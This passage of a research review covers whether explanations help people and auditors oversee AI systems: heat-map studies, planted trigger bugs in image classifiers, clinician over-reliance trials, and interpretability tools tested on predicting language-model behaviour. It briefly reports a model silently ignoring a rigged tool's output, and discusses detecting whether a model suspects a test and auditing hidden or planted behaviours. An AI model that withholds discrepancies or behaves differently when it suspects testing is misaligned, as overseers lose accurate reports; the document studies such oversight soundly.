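The maps often contained the right information. Adebayo and colleagues trained another model on images of birds in front of skies and dogs in front of bamboo. It classified 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests as if the animals were there, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the weight to the background, using a similarity score that gives identical images 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. But the researchers knew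 what to look for and had images that contained it.

Several attribution methods that pass scores backward through the network gave nearly the same maps after researchers reset its upper layers to untrained values. A tester who relied on these maps could miss that part of the network no longer worked.

### Known and unknown cues

An engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays may not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal this kind of problem. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues: a tag, stripes or a blurred background.

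The researchers used a counterfactual experiment to test whether each model had learned its cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They classed a model as faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10%. An engineer who suspected the tag could run the same experiment without heat maps.

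Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, even for models that ignored it. The table shows how closely the maps resembled an ideal map with all the weight on the tag.

| Images | Gradient, faulty model | Gradient, sound model | Integrated Gradients, faulty model | Integrated Gradients, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
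| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For images of dogs, the gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more when the model did not use it than when it did. An engineer who sees a bright spot over the tag could therefore reject a sound model. Attribution maps can support a suspicion about a visible cue, but they are weak evidence unless they are compared with maps from a sound model. Even researchers who knew about the blurred background had trouble detecting it.

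If the images don't contain the tag, no map can highlight it, so the engineer would have to notice something odd about the maps of ordinary images. For three of the four attribution methods, these maps differed between faulty and sound models, with similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer usually has no sound version of the model to compare with, and a difference between maps doesn't identify the cue.

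The paper also reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. One group knew that the models might rely on spurious cues, and the other did not. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user, and a method that finds the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

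| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who got no warning, each of the three explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. The change was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people became less sure of the model without rejecting it. The median rating fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV. A warning alone didn't help, since people who got one without an explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one. To use TCAV, someone must first put the suspected cue on the list of concepts, so it tests a suspicion the user already has.

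### Searching for planted bugs

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested tools that look for unknown bugs. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, they planted 12 bugs in an image classifier. Each bug made a particular trigger produce a particular wrong label. For example, a fork in the picture could make the classifier report a cicada. Other triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, or textures that covered the whole image.

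The researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained a trigger patch and checked whether the maps highlighted it. Most methods did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier. This was an easy version of the task, because someone looking for an unknown bug would not have an image containing the trigger.

They then tested nine tools that create or search for image features that cause a chosen wrong label. These tools don't need an example of the trigger. A thousand people used the resulting pictures to try to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool, and none of the tools worked well for textures. Real bugs may be harder to find, because planted bugs tend to create strong associations and an auditor looking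 for real bugs has no list of eight options.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, new tools beat the earlier results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that helping people diagnose such bugs reliably was still difficult. But skilled users can do better than the surveys suggest. Users of the third-place entry, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), identified all four of the competition's secret bugs. The tool measures a classifier's response to concepts expressed in words, so a user can quickly test many guesses.

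### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Overseers often work under time pressure, and one risk is over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect advice from an AI system. Heat maps could reduce over-reliance if they showed that the system had relied on the wrong part of an image.

A randomized trial with 457 clinicians in 13 US states tested this idea. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from this baseline, in percentage points.

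| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. Heat maps reduced the harm by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful effect is still possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm.

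A systematic bias makes errors predictable, so someone who knew about the bias could have told the clinicians when the model would fail. No group in the trial received this information.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them attributions. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions or diagnostic accuracy, they counted 23 as positive. That count overstates the benefit of explanations, because in some of the 23 studies the AI's predictions helped but explaining them added little or nothing.

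In one of the studies counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. The gain from adding the heat maps was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the scans again. The evidence as a whole is also weak, since almost two-thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

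Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance, for example by presenting contrasting views of a case.

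The results look much better when researchers ask people about understanding or trust. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of 33 studies and trust in 24 of 33. But more trust is harmful when the model is wrong, and people's opinions of an explanation may be a poor guide to how they use it.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, watched 19 intensive-care doctors choose drug doses for a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. A screen showed safe or unsafe advice written by the researchers, along with four kinds of explanation. The doctors' eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the advice itself. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe,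 but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each kind didn't correlate with how much they looked at it.

### Agreement has a cost

An explanation can make people more likely to follow an AI system whether it is right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured both effects in a study of visual reasoning puzzles:

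| Information shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Predicted probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |

The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, and neither explanations, heat maps nor probabilities clearly improved accuracy beyond what the AI's answer provided. But the figures show why the value of an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and the percentages stay the same, people do better with the explanation when

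$$0.842p + 0.162(1-p) > 0.758p + 0.375(1-p)$$

This is true when $p$ is above about 0.72. The explanation could therefore help on average but still do harm in a slice where the AI is usually wrong.

The content of an explanation can also make people more cautious. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that people's reliance on a language model's answer depends partly on whether its explanation contains inconsistencies. This can help people catch only errors that are visible in the explanation.

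Examples may help people more than attributions do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments, one with tabular data and one with text, in which people saw either attributions or examples similar to the case they were judging. Only the examples improved their overall performance. A similar case with a known answer can be evidence of the right answer, whereas an attribution describes only the model.

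### Telling people where the AI is weak

Cabrera and colleagues tested the other kind of explanation by telling people how accurate an AI was on particular types of cases. They recruited 225 people online, 16 of whom they excluded from the analysis, and gave each person one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answers. A third group saw the AI's answers and, whenever a case was of a type the AI did badly on, a statement such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance."

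Each person labeled 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of the five items in one difficult group and 20% of the five in another. For birds, the difficult groups were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker.

This study tested failure conditions under nearly ideal circumstances. Cabrera and colleagues set the AI's answers in advance instead of using a real model, so the statements about its failures were correct by design. Real descriptions of slices are often wrong. Participants also didn't have to recognize when a condition applied, because the statement appeared next to the relevant items.

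| Task | AI with statements, compared with working alone | AI with statements, compared with AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 6 to 22 points better | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points better | No significant difference |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for overall accuracy. People with the AI and the statements did better than people working alone on two of the three tasks, but these comparisons combine the effects of the AI and the statements. The last column isolates the effect of the statements, and none of its differences was significant. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

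The one clear gain over the AI alone was for woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers. They recovered when a statement warned them, which corrected their over-reliance on the AI in cases they could handle themselves.

The satellite images left less room for improvement. People were right about 90% of the time without help, and many spotted the AI's errors without a statement.

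The statements also failed to improve accuracy on the difficult groups of reviews, for a different reason. People working alone were right on only 56% of the reviews, so participants had little basis of their own for overruling the AI. They could still have used the statement, because the AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either real or fake, so always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

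Cabrera and colleagues also think the statements made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was usually right. This is plausible, but they don't report a significant difference from the AI-only group on those items. They also told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, when it was right on only 73.3% of the items. The statements partly corrected this claim, so they may have looked more useful than they would have if people had been told the AI's true accuracy.

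### Conditions found by a search

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, went further by using real models and an automated search. Their program, IntegrAI, compares the AI's answers with people's answers and with records of when people relied on the AI. It looks for groups of cases where people should change how much they rely on the AI. A language model then describes each group, for example as uncongested highways at night, and refines the description using counterexamples.

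People learned about these groups in short lessons. They answered an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of the group and how accurate the AI and people were on it. The first task was to decide whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI | 77.2% |
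| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with reminders | 79.9% |
| People with AI and reminders only | 81.4% |
| People with AI, after practice on Domino's groups | 80.4% |

The reminders appeared during the task and recommended using or ignoring the AI. Only the lessons without reminders gave a significant improvement over people with AI (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Encouragingly, the combined accuracy was higher than that of people or the AI alone, but the drop when reminders were added suggests that the benefit may be fragile. The comparison with Domino doesn't show which search is better, because people who practiced on its groups got feedback on examples but no descriptions.

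Everyone in the study, including people who got no lessons, had read a card with the AI's accuracy overall and on several kinds of image. The card listed the AI as 62% accurate on images with one to four traffic lights. This is true but hard to use, because a person has to know whether an image contains a traffic light to tell whether the entry applies. A highway at night is easier to recognize because the viewer doesn't need to know whether there is a traffic light.

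The second task was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. People got 52.8% right alone and 75.0% with the AI, while the AI alone got 72.9%. People who were also given lessons scored about the same (74.4%). Mozannar and colleagues attribute this to the AI being much more accurate than people, and to GPT-3.5's explanations, which often expressed uncertainty. When the AI is much more accurate than its user, the user should take over on fewer kinds of question.

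### When a warning helps

A true failure condition improves decisions only if the person has something better to do than follow the AI. Suppose a slice contains a share $\pi$ of all cases, the AI's accuracy inside it is $a$, and a person who takes over there has accuracy $h$. Handing the whole slice to the person changes overall accuracy by

$$\pi\,(h-a)$$

The stop-sign detector finds 40% of signs in photographs taken on rainy nights, which make up 8% of all the photographs. An operator who finds 70% of the signs in those images would raise overall accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while one who finds only 30% would lower it by 0.8 points. The description of when the detector fails is equally true for both operators, but the second needs another option, such as slowing the car down or not driving on rainy nights.

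People can perform worse after a warning than they do without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, using cases similar to those in the team's earlier trial with 457 clinicians. The AI hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and also hid a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong, so the message was a far more precise warning than most failure conditions could provide.

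| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The first row is a share of all decisions. The second and third rows show errors among patients who didn't need a treatment and patients who did. When the AI deferred, clinicians no longer gave more unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but they still missed more necessary ones. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the overall drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

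Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. The cases without AI always came first, so the order of the cases could explain part of the difference.

Experience with decision-support software might help. Among clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the AI deferred, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors.

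### The missing comparison

A search found no trial that gave some people attributions and others failure conditions for the same model. The closest was *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), in which people learned from examples when to rely on an AI that answered questions about a text. One group saw examples that represented regions of similar cases, and another saw examples chosen with LIME. The experiment therefore compared two ways of choosing examples. It doesn't separate the two kinds of explanation, because the first group also saw the words LIME weighted most heavily in each region.

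Mozannar and colleagues report that in this earlier work, only half of the participants correctly worked out what the regions had in common. Those who did made significantly better decisions, though they may simply have been more capable or attentive. The result was still one reason for having IntegrAI write the descriptions.

Comparing results across the existing studies can't replace a direct trial. The people who saw heat maps were mostly clinicians working on difficult cases, while those who saw statements about the groups a model does poorly on were recruited online and did simpler tasks. The AI systems also failed in different ways, and some of the statements were correct by design.

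A fair trial would use one real model and randomly assign people to see its predictions alone, with heat maps, with failure conditions, or with both. The failure conditions should come from a search on separate data, so that the trial includes the errors such searches produce. Researchers would need to report people's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong predictions, because a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

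Such a trial would have to be large. The trial of heat maps had about 230 clinicians in each group and estimated the effect of heat maps under the biased model to within five percentage points either way. At that precision, a true difference of about seven points would have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. A trial of the same size could show whether a failure condition removes most of the 11-point harm from a biased model, but it could easily miss a smaller advantage over heat maps.

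## Whether reading a language model's internals predicts its behavior on changed prompts

Researchers have also tested explanations of language models using AI agents instead of people. The agents read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Some agents could also use tools that turn the model's internal state into something readable.

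### Four tools for reading one transcript

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here, an activation means the whole list of numbers that one layer computes at one token. Four kinds of tool turn these numbers into explanations of single outputs.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The activation at one token | A short list of labeled patterns and their strengths |
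| Attribution graph | One prompt and one output token | A network of patterns that leads from the prompt to that token |
| Activation oracle | Activations from a passage, and a question | An answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder | The activation at one token | A short description in words |

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $h$ by adding up a few patterns $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

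$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The strength $a_i$ is zero for almost all the patterns. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are internal to the model, unlike the input features that LIME and SHAP score. The autoencoder learns them by reconstructing many activations, each from as few patterns as possible, and this training doesn't require them to make sense to people. A person or a language model labels each feature afterward by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass the usual check even if it describes something that only tends to occur together with what the feature does.

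An attribution graph also shows how internal features affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from such features. For one prompt, the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly $s$ acts on $t$. In an example that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin." When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento," which confirmed the step.

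An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations, such as whether the text that produced them is positive. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, and in others it had to give the words before or after a given activation. Oracles sometimes make up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that they are hard to evaluate, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone.

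Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for a question. Their tool consists of two adapted copies of the model. One copy writes a short text $z$ about an activation $h$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training makes the rebuilt activation $R(z)$ as close as possible to the original by minimizing

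$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and had relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

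However, the training rewards only reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. Before the main training, the copy that writes the texts learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides some evidence for their argument from a test in which these guesses were entirely implausible. The autoencoder still reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for recurring themes and confirming any finding with another method.

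### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on changed versions of an input. To measure it, they needed many behaviors with known causes. They built a program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has four steps:

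1. Collect 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag an unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single response.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and uses the same question to measure how often the behavior occurs.
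4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard weak investigations.

In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b." The agent tried other edits too:

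| Edit | Responses that misstated the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Request to find bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Parameters renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
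| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

The rest of the script had little effect. The error was common only when both names suggested the limits of a range. With 30 responses per edit, the differences among the last five rows could be due to chance.

The agent's written explanation is less reliable than these measurements. In it, the agent rejects the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to be helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they tested the tools using only the measured effects of the edits.

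### The test of three tools

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points in either direction. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim was true. Adding the comment changed it by 13 points, so that claim would be false. Renaming them "upper" and "lower" changed it by 30 points, which was too close to the threshold to use. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from an edit the agent had thought worth testing.

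Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose edits changed several things at once, and claims that another agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

A predictor agent read the transcript and gave the probability that a claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. With either autoencoder, each call could cover up to 32 tokens. The table shows AUROCs for the claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance level.

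| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools produced better predictions than reading the transcript, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus predict Qwen3-8B's behavior, even when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. Changing the number of calls or tokens made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning each tool's prompts and settings.

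The tools also failed to help on the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering, so the filters don't explain the result. The predictors' scores leave room for improvement, but the best achievable score is unknown because some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without running them.

### Why the texts didn't help

The outputs usually described both the thing that the edit would change and the behavior, but seldom connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's texts for 479 true claims. The texts that the predictor requested explicitly stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Running the autoencoder on every token of the transcripts raised the share to 1.2%.

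Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they contained some information about which claims were true. But the predictor could already get most of that information from the transcript, and adding the clues to its predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

The texts also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims. Two examples from earlier runs show how the same inference can succeed or fail.

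In the first, Gemma recommended a language model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's texts never mentioned that MiniLM can't do this, and the predictor correctly concluded that the edit wouldn't help.

In the second, Gemma had to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected." It invented a story about secret donations to charity. The text for the word "Crew" mentioned only a television show from the 1960s, so the predictor concluded that the word didn't matter. But replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story. So if these texts don't mention a possible cause, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

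One possible reason is that an activation is the result of the model's computation on the original prompt, while its response to another prompt also depends on its weights. Two models could have the same activations on one prompt but respond differently when a word changes, just as two models with the same SHAP scores can.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some evidence that reading a model's internals can predict its behavior on changed prompts. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see if its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's text whether the mark had misled the model.

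Bazzani and Mossing also built an improved autoencoder, which used activations from more layers and earlier tokens and was penalized for false statements. It did better on most of their other tests but not on this one, and training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't help either. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, but their experiments can't rule out that the information is present in a form that current tools miss.

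### What the test left out

The predictors could read the models' activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this limit because a predictor that could intervene would partly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. But researchers normally check these tools' outputs by intervening. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found texts suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit." They changed the rabbit to a mouse in one of the texts, converted the difference back into activations, and added it to the model's activations. The model then switched to a "mouse" rhyme about half the time. The test doesn't measure how useful the tools are when combined with such experiments.

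It also didn't include attribution graphs, which might do better because they are the only one of the four tools that represents effects of one internal feature on another. Ameisen and colleagues compared the strength of the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of switching off the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. However, they kept the prompt the same, and an edited prompt can activate different features altogether.

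The graphs also don't explain why the model draws information from particular earlier tokens, which is sometimes the crucial step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer to a feature that marks text following "(b)." It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

Anyone who can run a model can edit the prompt and count the results, so predicting the outcome isn't useful in itself. The tools matter most for questions that an edit can't settle, such as whether a model suspected a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts from 11 evaluations more realistic, and references to testing in the autoencoder's texts fell or stayed the same for each evaluation. This fits with the model having suspected a test, but Šekrst and Geld object that an activation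 that only reflected how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way. The results from CHIVE give some reason for caution here, because the tools didn't help on questions where researchers could check the answers.

Defenders often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models, without showing them the autoencoder's texts, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The test was small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have influenced their wording. The tools may also be more useful for noticing a problem in the first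 place, and they have helped agents find behaviors that researchers had planted in models.

### Training models to predict their own behavior

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change its behavior, then trained it on the measured answer. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3.5-397B had investigated its own behavior, so its improvement didn't depend on a stronger model finding the causes.

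Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations they hadn't trained on. Their AUROCs were within 0.03 of those of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training. They also improved on artificial test conversations, although the training prompts came mostly from real ones.

Another test planted hints in prompts, a case the training had not specifically covered. In some prompts, the user gave an opinion about who was to blame in a personal dispute. Others were exam questions with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The first figure in each cell is how often it said yes when removing the hint did change its answer, and the second is how often it said yes when doing so made little difference.

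| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, so their answers were nearly useless. After training, the larger model still missed most of the cases where a hint had mattered.

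The improvement doesn't seem to come from a model's access to its own internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal amounts of data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. An auditor could therefore train a separate model to make these predictions instead of relying on the suspect model's honesty.

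Training models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which made strong models' predictions less accurate. Other researchers are already using CHIVE to collect more data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes running it on 4,000 prompts with a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

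### From one prompt to a failure condition

The experiments with randomNum establish a cause of Gemma's error on one function. They suggest that Gemma would also misstate what other functions return when their parameter names imply the wrong limits, but testing this requires trying such functions. The error persisted when the agent removed the rest of the script, but that test still used randomNum.

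Other investigations suggest failure conditions of different breadth. A model asked to convert code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did this on other MATLAB prompts but never on prompts for R or JavaScript, so "requests for MATLAB code" is a plausible failure condition. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when that show came first but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. In its written reasoning, the model gave the show's popularity as the reason. It may favor whatever comes first in a list, but that would need testing with other lists.

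Studies of circuits, the internal components and connections that produce an output, suggest that only part of a mechanism stays the same when the prompt changes. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of 500 connections for different phrasings of one query and found 66 connections common to all of them. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording a rating task preserved many of the components but changed some of the connections. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. The features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random features, but the rest of the circuit varied.

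Even a simple behavior may not always involve the same internal feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during," and no feature was active on all of them. An auditor who looks only for a feature that was important on one prompt could therefore miss the same behavior on another.

To test a failure condition, an auditor has to measure the effect on many prompts. Suppose the auditor makes the same kind of edit to $m$ prompts and collects $n$ responses to each version. If the prompts are a random sample, the variance of the estimated average effect is

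$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true effect varies between prompts and $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in a single pair of responses. Collecting more responses reduces only the second term. If the effect typically varies by 30 percentage points between prompts, one prompt leaves a standard error of at least 30 points, however many responses the auditor collects. With 36 prompts and 30 responses to each version, it falls to about five points.

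The auditor should choose these prompts without first checking whether the model fails on them. CHIVE investigates only prompts where an odd behavior has already appeared in at least 30% of responses, so the error rates it measures are likely to be higher than they would be on other prompts of the same kind.

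## What helps auditors find hidden behaviors in language models

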